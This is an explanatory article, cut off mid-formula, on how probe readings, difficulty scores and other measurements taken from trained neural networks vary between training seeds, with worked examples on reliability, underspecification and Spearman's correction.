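# How measurements read from neural networks vary between training runs, and training objectives that reduce the variation

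## Representations, readouts and training seeds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, computes a loss (a number for how wrong the outputs are) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The program also makes random choices, so two runs of the same code on the same data end with different weights. The two networks usually predict about equally well, so someone who only wants predictions can use either. The difference matters when researchers treat a number found inside a trained network as a fact about the data or the network. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, treats such a network as a measuring instrument and warns that ambiguities that are harmless for prediction, such as a rotation of the internal axes, can matter a good deal for measurement.

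A *representation* is the vector of internal activations, or sometimes of learned weights, that a network assigns to an input or an item. For example, the network in a photo-sorting app computes a list of numbers for each photo, and the app can group photos of the same beach because their lists are similar. A *readout* is a function, usually linear, that turns a representation into a number or a label. The app multiplies each number in the list by an output weight and adds up the products to get a score for "animal". A *probe* is a readout that someone fits after training, on a frozen representation, to detect a property they choose, such as whether the photographer stood outdoors. A *derived measurement* is any quantity that people compute from a trained network and then treat as a fact, such as a ranking of the photos from easiest to hardest to classify.

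Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier, which they called a probe, to the features at each layer of a network. Fitting a probe does not change the network, because no training signal flows back into it. A probe is usually written as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W and b are the probe's own weights, and g turns the result into a label or a probability. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found that researchers interpret good accuracy in different ways: as a sign that a representation is of high quality, that the information in it is readable, or that the information is extractable. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions. A linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that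 the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists where those choices enter. They determine the initial weights, the order of the examples, how data augmentation alters each example (for instance by cropping or mirroring a photo), and which units dropout switches off during training. Graphics processors add some randomness that no seed controls. In the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested, engineers can only turn it off, which reduces speed by about 15%. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021)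 held every other factor constant and got identical predictions from run to run on an ordinary processor, but on a graphics processor the weights still diverged within 100 steps.

Very small differences between two training runs can lead to different networks. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) used separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, and trained image classifiers thousands of times. Varying only the initial weights produced a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points in test accuracy, nearly the same as the 0.160 produced by varying all three. In short training runs, slightly changing a single weight at the start made pairs of networks disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity in an early "chaotic" phase, but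 it faded quickly as training continued.

*Retraining variation* is the change in a measurement when researchers train the network again with another seed. *Refit noise* is the change when they keep the network frozen and refit only the probe or other instrument. The two are easy to confuse in papers because both are reported with a list of seeds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each probe on Gemini, Google's language model, with 100 seeds. A better probe architecture cut the test loss from 0.064 to 0.025, over thirteen times the gain from picking a good seed, but this comparison concerns only refit noise. Refit noise can even be zero, as in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), where probe training was fully deterministic once the seed and the stored activations were fixed. That result doesn't show how a retrained network would behave.

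Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello, or the next frame of a small simulated world of moving discs. They then fitted probes that recover the board or the discs' positions. Over three training seeds, the standard deviation of the probes' skill score never exceeded 0.004, and refitting the linear probe on a fixed network moved the score by at most 0.0007. Other quantities from the same networks varied more than this decoding score. On a simplified form of Othello, one method of overwriting a network's internal state to change its next prediction had a score with a standard deviation of 0.32 across seeds, on a scale from −1 to +1, with the method's settings held fixed.

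### A network turned by ninety degrees

Suppose the last hidden layer of the photo app's network has two units, so it represents each photo as a pair of numbers (h₁, h₂). The output weights are (1, 2), so the animal score is h₁ + 2h₂, and a positive score means "animal". A researcher fits a probe for "outdoors" and finds that it needs only h₁, which is positive for the outdoor photos and negative for the indoor ones.

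Rotating every pair (h₁, h₂) by 90 degrees anticlockwise gives (−h₂, h₁), and rotating the output weights the same way changes them from (1, 2) to (−2, 1). These rotations require changing only the weights into and out of the hidden layer. If the units are linear, another seed could have produced the rotated network as easily as the original.

| Photo | Old pair | New pair | Animal score (old and new) | Old probe, old network | Old probe, new network | Refitted probe, new network |
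|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, outdoors | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 5 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| B, outdoors | (2, −2) | (2, 2) | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C, indoors | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| D, indoors | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −4 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

For photo A, the old network computes 1×3 + 2×1 = 5, and the new one computes (−2)×(−1) + 1×3 = 5. The distance between photos A and B is √10, about 3.2, in both networks. The same holds for any turn, which can be written as a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I. The new score is (Qw)ᵀ(Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = wᵀh, which is the old score, and Q leaves the length of every difference h − h′ unchanged. The loss is therefore the same for both networks, so training does not favor either.

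The first coordinate has changed for three of the four photos. The old probe still uses that coordinate, so on the new network it gets A and D wrong, which is no better than chance. A probe fitted to the new network uses the second coordinate and classifies all four photos correctly, with exactly the readings that the old probe gave on the old network.

How much of this freedom a real network has depends on its activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) list the cases in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If the units are linear, any invertible matrix can replace Q, including ones that stretch and shear. With tanh, an S-shaped function, the allowed changes are swapping units and flipping their signs. A 90-degree turn is still exact because it is a swap plus a flip, but a 45-degree turn is not. With ReLU, which sets negative values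 to zero, the only allowed changes are swapping units and rescaling them by positive factors. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, apply the same algebra to the last features of an image classifier, which reach the output through a linear layer. Those features come out of a ReLU, so they are never negative. The network therefore cannot produce every rotated version of them, and the symmetry is only approximate.

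An approximate match in geometry seems to be enough for exchanging parts of networks between runs, if the representation is described in a way that doesn't depend on its coordinates. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed each image to two numbers, so the representations could be plotted directly. Across runs, the points kept nearly the same distances from each other but had different coordinates. The group then joined the compressing half of one run to the reconstructing half of another, which is equivalent to carrying over a probe. The reconstruction error on the digits rose from 0.66 to 97.79. When they instead described each image by its angles to a fixed set of reference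 images, and trained the networks on that description, the exchange raised the error only from 1.18 to 2.83. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) compares such differences between representations to different languages expressing one concept in different words.

Distances between representations can change even when the network's predictions do not. Adding a third hidden unit to the network above, with a value of 5 for photo A, 0 for the others, and an output weight of zero, leaves every prediction the same but increases the distance from A to B from 3.2 to 5.9. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that adding, duplicating and rescaling features accounts for every effect that a broad class of function-preserving changes can have on a hidden layer. They also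 showed networks with exactly the same function whose tables of similarities between inputs were almost uncorrelated. Equal predictions therefore do not guarantee the near-constant distances that Moschella and colleagues observed, which reflect how training tends to turn out.

### Presence, direction and value

"Did the measurement replicate?" runs together three questions that the turned network keeps apart.

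- Is the information present in every run? To find out, fit a new probe in each network and compare accuracies. Here the answer is yes.
- Does it lie in the same direction? To find out, carry the old probe over, or compare the two probes' weight vectors. Here they stand at right angles.
- Does each item get the same value? To find out, compare the readings photo by photo. Here the answer depends on what one reads. The refitted probe returns 3, 2, −1 and −2, as before, whereas the first coordinates of the two networks correlate at only 0.08 across the four photos.

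Showing that a property is present in each run's representations does little to establish that probes read the same values from them. Two probes that each classify 90 of 100 photos correctly may make their ten errors on different photos, in which case they have the same accuracy but disagree on 20 photos. The steady skill scores that Brodjian and colleagues report are evidence of presence, but they do not on their own establish that the probes agree on each board or disc. Presence is enough to support the claim that a given kind of network encodes the state of a board. Reusing one run's direction in another requires the directions to match, and discarding the hardest tenth of a dataset requires the values to match.

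### Reliability

For values there is a standard yardstick, which Li and Ni take over from the theory of psychological tests. They write the measurement of item i in run s as a target value plus noise, where the target is the item's average over all the runs that one might have done. Let τ² be the variance of these run-averaged values across items, and σ² the variance of the noise from run to run. Then

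reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Reliability is the share of the variance between items in a single training run that comes from differences in their averages across runs rather than from noise specific to that run.

If four photos have difficulty scores that average 2, 4, 6 and 8 over many runs, the variance of these averages is 5. If each score independently shifts up or down by 1 at random in each run, the noise variance is 1 and the reliability is 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83. If the shift is 3, the noise variance is 9 and the reliability falls to 5/(5 + 9), or 0.36. A single run may then easily rank the photo that averages 4 above the one that averages 6. Averaging over K runs divides the noise variance by K, so averaging nine runs of the noisier score raises its reliability back to 0.83.

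Reliability depends on the set of items as well as the method. With only the two middle photos, the variance of the averages drops to 1, and the reliability under the smaller noise is 0.5, even though the network and the score are unchanged. Because the target is an average over runs, a score can be perfectly reliable and still wrong if every run makes the same mistake.

### Where the variation comes from

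Readings differ between runs for three main reasons. First, networks with identical predictions can hold the same information along different axes (*coordinate freedom*). Second, different functions can reach the same loss, so the runs differ in what they compute. Third, the measurement method has estimation error, since probes fitted to different limited samples would differ even if the network were frozen.

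Coordinate freedom is the easiest of these to correct, because researchers can undo much of it after training by fitting a rotation from one run's axes to another's (Procrustes alignment). Rotation doesn't help if the runs learned different functions. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU units on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. From random starts, training reached six distinct solutions in two families. All six solve the task, but the two families compute different functions, and the similarities between inputs in one family are nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. Uniqueness theorems state conditions under which the data and the objective rule out such differences.

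A probe can be accurate even when its direction is poorly estimated. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes with 2,049 parameters, each trained on only 64 examples. Many different planes separate 64 points in so many dimensions, so the direction the probe finds can depend largely on the sample. The paper's check is to redraw the examples 200 times, refit the probe each time, and accept the original direction as stable only if the refitted directions have an average cosine with it above 0.8 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

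Choosing a different readout can also reduce the variation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weight vectors of 150 probes on two language models with the difference between the average representations of the two classes. The class difference was stable for each task and layer, while the weight vector changed with the questions in the training set. The two also pointed in different directions, as the weight vector's median cosine with a vector almost identical to the class difference was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

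## Two temperature models with equal error and different readings

Mercury expands with heat in a known way, and the maker of a mercury thermometer relies on that relation to mark the scale. A model that learns to estimate temperature from other sensors instead gets its formula from the training data and from choices such as the type of model and the loss. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, treats this as a source of uncertainty distinct from random noise, because the user doesn't fully know how the model turns its inputs into a reading.

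Žliobaitė argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that two equally accurate models may give different readings of the same thing unless the training objective constrains the measurement itself. An ordinary objective rewards only low error, and many formulas can have equally low error.

### The definition of measurement stability

A measurement is stable, on Žliobaitė's definition, if any two legitimate models give equivalent readings for the same observation. In symbols, for all such models m₁ and m₂, every observation o, and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

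m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c).

Here φ₁ and φ₂ turn the observation into the inputs or internal features that each model uses, which may differ between the models. The sign ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, so a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer can agree. The photo network that was turned by ninety degrees also passes if the measurement is the refitted probe's reading. The definition sets no tolerance, so users have to decide how many degrees count as a disagreement.

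Žliobaitė calls the models that must agree "admissible realizations". These follow the same stated training protocol and differ only in things that a test of predictive accuracy does not settle, such as the seed or the data sample. Elsewhere in the paper, the term also includes a different instrument if people intend it to measure the same quantity. A model of surface temperature is not an admissible alternative to a model of air temperature, because it changes the target. Whether a measurement counts as stable can depend on which realizations the user admits, since it can be stable across seeds but not across sensors.

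Passing the usual tests does not show that a model's readings would stay the same if it were retrained. Suppose thermometer A reads 2 degrees too high on warm days and 2 degrees too low on cold days, and thermometer B does the reverse. Both are off by 2 degrees on those days, but their readings differ by 4 degrees.

- Generalisation means low error on new data. Both thermometers have a root-mean-square error of 2 degrees on any new set of days.
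- Calibration means that the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. All the errors have the same size, so an interval of a given width contains the true temperature equally often for A and for B.
- Robustness means that small disturbances of the input do not change a model's output much. Both thermometers can be robust, because the test compares each one only with itself.

Yet A reads 4 degrees above B on every warm day and 4 degrees below it on every cold one.

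### The air quality experiment

Žliobaitė illustrates the problem with the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Air Quality* (2016), which contains 9,358 hourly records from a device with five metal oxide gas sensors. The device stood at road level in a polluted part of an Italian city from March 2004 to February 2005. Two linear regressions estimated the temperature from relative humidity, absolute humidity and different gas sensors. Model A used the sensors aimed at carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while model B used those aimed at non-methane hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide.

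Žliobaitė used the first 60% of the records, in time order, for training and the last 20% for testing. The 20% in between was left out so that the relation between the sensors and the temperature had time to change. According to the repository's description of the data, the sensors drift.

The two models had comparable mean squared errors in both periods. To check calibration, Žliobaitė built prediction intervals from the spread of the training errors and found that the test temperatures fell inside them at broadly similar rates for A and B. Adding random noise to the test inputs raised both errors similarly. However, the size and direction of the difference between the two readings varied systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the temperature reading is not well defined as a measurement, and that the framework gives no grounds for calling one model valid and the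 other invalid.

### What the experiment can show

The two models differ in their sensors, not in their seed. Both were fitted by ordinary least squares, which uses no random starting weights or random data order. The method has a single solution as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others, so running the code again would give the same two models and the same disagreement. The experiment illustrates the definition in its broader sense, but it provides no evidence about the effect of retraining.

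The usable dataset is also smaller than it looks, because the code drops every hour with a missing value in any column, and the reference column for non-methane hydrocarbons is empty for about 90% of the hours. This leaves at most about 900 hours, with fewer than 200 of them for testing.

The trend with temperature does suggest that something changed between the two periods. In a least squares fit, the covariance between the readings and the true temperature T equals the variance of T minus the mean squared error (MSE). Subtracting this equation for B from the one for A gives, on the training data,

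cov(A − B, T) = MSE of B − MSE of A.

If the training errors are equal, the models' disagreement cannot have a linear trend with temperature in the training period. A linear trend in the test period must then come from a difference between the periods, which fits Žliobaitė's view that the shift in time exposed the disagreement.

The models may not have had to disagree. Relative humidity is the moisture in the air as a share of the most that air can hold at that temperature, so the two humidity readings available to both models determine the temperature almost exactly. A linear formula cannot express this relation, so each model uses its own gas sensors to partly reduce the remaining error. More flexible models could probably have brought both errors close to zero, and then the models would have had to agree.

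### How far two accurate models can disagree

Accuracy limits disagreement when both models estimate the same labelled quantity on the same data. Let a and b be the two readings for an hour and t the true temperature. Then a − b = (a − t) − (b − t), so the disagreement is the difference between the two errors. Let E_A and E_B be the root-mean-square errors and D the root-mean-square disagreement. Squaring and averaging over the hours gives

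D² = E_A² + E_B² − 2 × (average product of the two errors).

The average product cannot be below −E_A × E_B, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So D² is at most (E_A + E_B)², and

D ≤ E_A + E_B.

Two thermometers with errors of 2 degrees each can disagree by at most 4 degrees. A and B reach this limit because their errors are always opposite. If the errors were uncorrelated and averaged zero, the disagreement would be √8, or about 2.8 degrees, and if they were identical, it would be zero.

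This limit applies to an average, so single readings can differ by much more. Two models could be perfect for 99 of 100 hours, then in the remaining hour one could read 20 degrees too high and the other 20 degrees too low. Each would still have a root-mean-square error of 2 degrees. But whenever two readings differ by 40 degrees, at least one is wrong by 20 or more. The true temperature is known in the air quality data, so a table of each model's errors at different temperatures would have revealed any large disagreement, even though the average over all temperatures can hide it.

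Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, write the disagreement in terms of a third model, the average of the first two:

D² = 2 × (MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2 × MSE of the average).

Two models with equal error can thus disagree only if their average is more accurate than either. The group uses this to bound the disagreement between networks that different people train independently. The average of two networks of size n is itself a network of size 2n, so its error cannot be lower than that of the best network of size 2n. Suppose the lowest possible mean squared error is 4.0 at size n and 3.9 at size 2n. Two networks of size n that reach 4.0 then have a D² of at most 2 × (8.0 − 7.8) = 0.4, or a disagreement of about 0.6 degrees. The bound is only this tight if training comes close to the best network of its size, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

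### Internal quantities and shifted data

Both errors in the bound are measured from a true value t. An internal quantity, such as the third coordinate of a hidden layer, has no true value, so the bound does not apply to it. In Li and Ni's image classifiers, the reliability of a single feature coordinate across seeds was 0.003, although the classifiers were trained on the same task. Eaton and colleagues point out that the weights of their networks can differ arbitrarily even when the predictions agree.

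A probe is an intermediate case because its labels limit how often two accurate probes can classify the same input differently, but not the angle between their directions. A score for how hard a photo is to classify usually has no label, so the classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether another training run would reproduce the score.

The bound still holds on new data, but only with the models' errors on that data, which can be large even when their errors on familiar data are small. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, provide evidence about seeds, which the temperature experiment lacks. They adapted a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings, starting from identical weights and changing only the seed. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the word error rates of the six runs lay within 0.04 percentage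 points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection, the rates spanned 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest error.

The group wanted to measure how unequally the model serves different speakers. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate of the ethnic groups in a third collection, the six runs spanned 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide, so a researcher with one run would have understated the uncertainty. For gaps between age groups and between genders, however, the degree of audio compression mattered more than the seed. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech also reduced the seed's influence on most measures.

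Economists also use the term "measurement stability" when they apply a measurement to new data, but with a different meaning. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) uses it for the assumption that something such as deforestation appears in satellite images in the same way in two samples. Good predictive performance does not show whether that assumption holds either.

### Underspecification

Ginjala and colleagues describe their result as a case of *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which Žliobaitė also builds on. Related work uses the names "Rashomon effect" and "predictive multiplicity".

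Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days L that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/L, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and L is 10, and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per day if β is 0.7 and L is 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%. The pair that the fitting program returns depends on its starting value of L.

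D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives from groups of closely correlated gene variants. The models performed about equally well on British test subjects but varied far more on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between a model's performance on the two populations was only 0.135. They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, 75.9% with a spread of 0.11 points, but this left considerable ambiguity about how they would perform on altered images.

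The paper distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor the wrong feature. In one case, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a classifier came to rely on the ink. Every run should learn that shortcut because it lowers the error on the training data, whereas underspecification makes runs differ from one another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for seed variance to statistical comparisons of medical imaging models, which raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better.

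D'Amour and colleagues mostly ask how well the different predictors perform in new conditions. Žliobaitė asks whether the predictors agree on the quantity, which is easier to check because it doesn't require the true values.

### Causes of instability and what to do about it

Žliobaitė distinguishes two causes of unstable measurements. The first is that the data cannot determine the quantity, no matter how much data there is. For example, researchers who have only the early growth rate cannot determine the transmission rate. The second is that the data could determine the quantity, but the learning procedure allows several answers, as with the temperature in the air quality data. Comparing models can show that a measurement is unstable, but not which cause is responsible.

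The remedy depends on whether the data determine the quantity. If they do, a better model or a tighter objective can help. The data don't determine the transmission rate β, so epidemiologists bring in outside data, for instance on how long patients remain infectious. An objective that made every run return the same β would not make that β any more likely to be correct.

Žliobaitė advises training several admissible models, reporting how much their readings differ alongside their accuracy, and preferring the kind of model whose readings agree more, even if it is somewhat less accurate. No test of a single model can replace this comparison. Models whose readings disagree too much can still be useful for prediction, but users should not treat their outputs as measurements.

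The first two steps seem hard to object to, apart from the extra training they require. The preference for stable models needs more care, because a formula that gives the same temperature for every hour is perfectly stable and useless. Žliobaitė accepts that agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Averaging may also be better than switching to a less accurate model. If two models each have a mean squared error of 4 and disagree by 2 degrees, their average has a mean squared error of 3, by the identity from Eaton and colleagues. Neither averaging nor choosing the stable model would help with the skin lesions, where all the runs could agree because they all rely on the ink.

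## Difficulty scores and feature coordinates of image classifiers

Averaging readings from several training runs helps when they scatter around a shared value, but not when they measure different things. For example, the third coordinate of a hidden layer may measure different things in different runs. Li and Ni found both situations when they retrained image classifiers with different seeds. They used ResNet-18s, which are convolutional networks with 18 layers, and trained them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections with 50,000 tiny training photos each. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, with about 500 training photos per class.

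### Two scores for the difficulty of a photo

Engineers who want to train on less data often rank the training examples by a difficulty score and discard part of the ranking. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed a score called EL2N (error L2 norm), which is the size of the network's error on an example early in training:

EL2N = ‖p − y‖,

where p lists the predicted probabilities of the classes and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If there are three classes and the network gives a photo of the first class the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is 0.37. For (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) the length is 1.21. Paul and colleagues discarded the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest scores, and networks trained on the rest were slightly more accurate than networks trained on everything.

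Dynamic uncertainty measures how much the probability of the true class fluctuates during training. If that probability is 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 after four epochs (passes through the training data), its standard deviation is 0.3. A photo that stays at 0.95 scores zero, and so does one that stays at 0.05, so the score is low both for photos that the network learns at once and for photos that it never learns, many of which have wrong labels. EL2N instead ranks the never-learned photos as the hardest. In *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) discarded the quarter of ImageNet photos with the lowest uncertainty. Training on the remaining photos gave 79.54% accuracy, compared with 79.58% for the full set.

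He and colleagues compute dynamic uncertainty by taking the standard deviation within sliding windows of ten epochs and averaging over the windows. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) uses the same form. Li and Ni use a single window that covers every epoch after the fifth. They also call their score dynamic uncertainty, but it is the same as the "variability" that Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues introduced for language data in *Dataset Cartography* (2020). Li and Ni's reliability figures apply to this simpler version.

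### Reliability over eight seeds

Li and Ni estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares two kinds of spread. Suppose two seeds give four photos the scores (1, 3), (5, 3), (5, 7) and (9, 7).

- The mean square within photos (MSW) is the variance of one photo's scores across seeds, averaged over the photos. Here it is 2.
- The mean square between photos (MSB) is the variance of the photos' average scores, multiplied by the number of seeds K. The averages are 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a variance of 6.67, so MSB is 13.3.

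If the photos did not really differ, both quantities would estimate the noise variance σ² and would be about equal. Real differences with variance τ² add Kτ² to MSB. This gives one estimate for the reliability of a single run and one for the average of K runs:

ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) × MSW)

ICC(1,K) = 1 − MSW / MSB.

In the example they are 0.74 and 0.85. The estimates can be negative when the photos' averages happen to differ less than they usually would from noise alone.

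On CIFAR-100, with eight seeds, the reliability of a single run was 0.58 for EL2N, taken at epoch 10 of 30, and 0.84 for dynamic uncertainty. So 42% of the variance in one run's EL2N scores was seed noise. Li and Ni computed these figures with a form of the ICC that removes any shift a seed applies equally to all photos. They also computed a simpler form on 300 random draws of four of the eight seeds, and the ranges for the two scores did not overlap. One likely reason for the gap is that EL2N depends on the network at one moment, whereas dynamic uncertainty summarises 25 epochs, which averages out some of the noise within a run. Swayamdipta and colleagues had found an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs with five seeds on WinoGrande, a set of language puzzles.

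### How many seeds are enough

If ρ₁ is the reliability of one run, the reliability of an average of K runs follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁).

The table's values come from applying the formula to the single-run reliabilities that Li and Ni report. For EL2N on CIFAR-100, the formula gives a reliability of 1.16/1.58 = 0.73 with two seeds and 1.74/2.16 = 0.81 with three, so exceeding 0.8 takes three seeds.

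| Score and dataset | One run | Three runs | Ten runs | Runs needed for 0.8 | Runs needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL2N, CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3 | 7 |
| EL2N, CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |
| Dynamic uncertainty, CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1 | 2 |
| Dynamic uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 2 | 3 |

Paul and colleagues define EL2N as an average over runs. They used ten runs throughout, found that scores from a single network worked less well for pruning, and saw little benefit beyond 10 to 20 runs. This is consistent with the table, since a tenth run adds less than 0.01 to the reliability.

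A reliability of 0.8 can still be too low for decisions about single photos. If scores follow a bell curve, two independent measurements with reliability ρ place a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the photos on opposite sides of the median. On CIFAR-100, this fraction is 30% for single EL2N runs, 20% for averages of three runs and 12% for averages of ten. An engineer who keeps the harder half of the data using three-run averages would make a different decision about one photo in five if they repeated the runs with new seeds.

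Direct measurements agree with this estimate. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained a smaller ResNet 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared averages over separate sets of five runs. From one set to another, 5 to 20% of the photos moved to the other half of the ranking, depending on the score. The bell-curve estimate of this share is 17% for five-run averages of EL2N on CIFAR-10. The typical photo moved by 3 to 10% of the length of the ranking.

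Kwok and colleagues also found that the scores of harder photos generally vary more between runs. Li and Ni saw the same for EL2N on CIFAR-10, where the rank correlation between a photo's average score and its variance across seeds was 0.74. On CIFAR-100 the correlation was only 0.15. A single reliability figure can therefore overstate how reliable the scores are for the hardest photos, which people inspect for wrong labels.

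Unstable difficulty scores can still produce stable results. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 with some labels deliberately corrupted, where the combined scores of three networks determined which photos were treated as important. Retraining the scoring networks with new seeds changed the final accuracy of each of three methods by less than 0.4 percentage points. Many photos near the cutoff are probably interchangeable for training, so keeping one instead of another has little effect on accuracy. But a claim that a particular photo is among the hardest depends on that photo's own score, which can change between runs.

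### Disagreement that does not come from retraining

Some disagreement between seeds would also appear if one network were measured twice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) separates this measurement noise from differences between training runs in reinforcement learning, where engineers label a problem's difficulty by sampling a model's answers and comparing its success rate with a threshold. With 32 answers per problem, the sets of problems labeled with a given difficulty for two separately trained models had an overlap of 0.751 (the number of shared problems divided by the number in either set). Two rounds of sampling from the same model had an overlap of only 0.798. Resampling alone therefore produced a disagreement of 0.202, which is 81% of the 0.249 measured between seeds. With 128 answers per problem, the share was 74%, though that figure comes from a single pair of seeds.

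A classifier computes practically the same probabilities each time it processes the same unaltered photo, so sampling noise should contribute little to EL2N scores. When a measurement involves sampling, the Spearman–Brown formula still describes the gain in reliability from more training runs, but drawing more samples from each model may take much less compute than training more models.

### Difficulty for which network?

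Because averaging worked, Paul and colleagues concluded that EL2N rankings are a property of the dataset and not of a particular network. They could also use scores from one architecture to prune data for another. The evidence from Kwok and colleagues supports a weaker claim. When they averaged each score over many runs and compared the different scores, a single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation, so the scores do measure a common form of difficulty. But changing the architecture shifted the average scores of many photos by more than seed noise could explain. For most scores, the values for eight well-chosen photos were enough to tell perfectly whether a network was a ResNet or a VGG, an older design.

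Averaging a difficulty score over more seeds brings it closer to the value for one architecture and training recipe, but it can't remove the architecture's own effect, which is the same in every run. The two findings are compatible because pruning needs only a rough ranking, which can carry over between architectures even when the scores of some photos change a great deal.

### Why noise weakens correlations

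EL2N and dynamic uncertainty may measure nearly the same thing even if their values from single runs correlate only moderately. Independent noise leaves the covariance of two scores unchanged on average, but it increases the spread of each score, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two spreads. If r* is the correlation between the run-averaged scores and ρ_X and ρ_Y are the reliabilities, the observed correlation is about

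r_obs = r* × √(ρ_X × ρ_Y).

If two scores have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.57. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed reversing this reduction by dividing the observed correlation by √(ρ_X × ρ_Y). The division is correct if the reliabilities are known and the errors of the two scores are independent, but in practice researchers have only estimates of the reliabilities.

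Li and Ni applied Spearman's correction separately within each class of CIFAR-100, using averages over two seeds and estimating the reliabilities from the same two seeds. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the largest was about 24,000.

Li and Ni attribute this to estimated reliabilities near zero, some as low as −0.06. Dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result. A negative product has no real square root, so their code replaced any product below one billionth with one billionth. The value of 24,000 mostly reflects that arbitrary choice.

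However, near-zero reliabilities can explain only a few of the 70 impossible values. In 97 of the 100 classes, both reliabilities passed a loose significance test, which requires an estimate above about 0.06 with 500 photos and two seeds. At least 67 of the impossible values therefore come from these classes.

A second cause probably matters more in those classes. When both scores come from the same training run, they share some of that run's noise. Li and Ni found that the errors of the two scores in the same run had a correlation of 0.28 on CIFAR-100, and Kwok and colleagues saw a similar effect for EL2N and the closely related gradient score, which predicted each other better within a run than their averages did. If c is the correlation between the errors, Spearman's division returns on average not r* but approximately

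r* + c × √((1 − ρ_X)(1 − ρ_Y) / (ρ_X × ρ_Y)).

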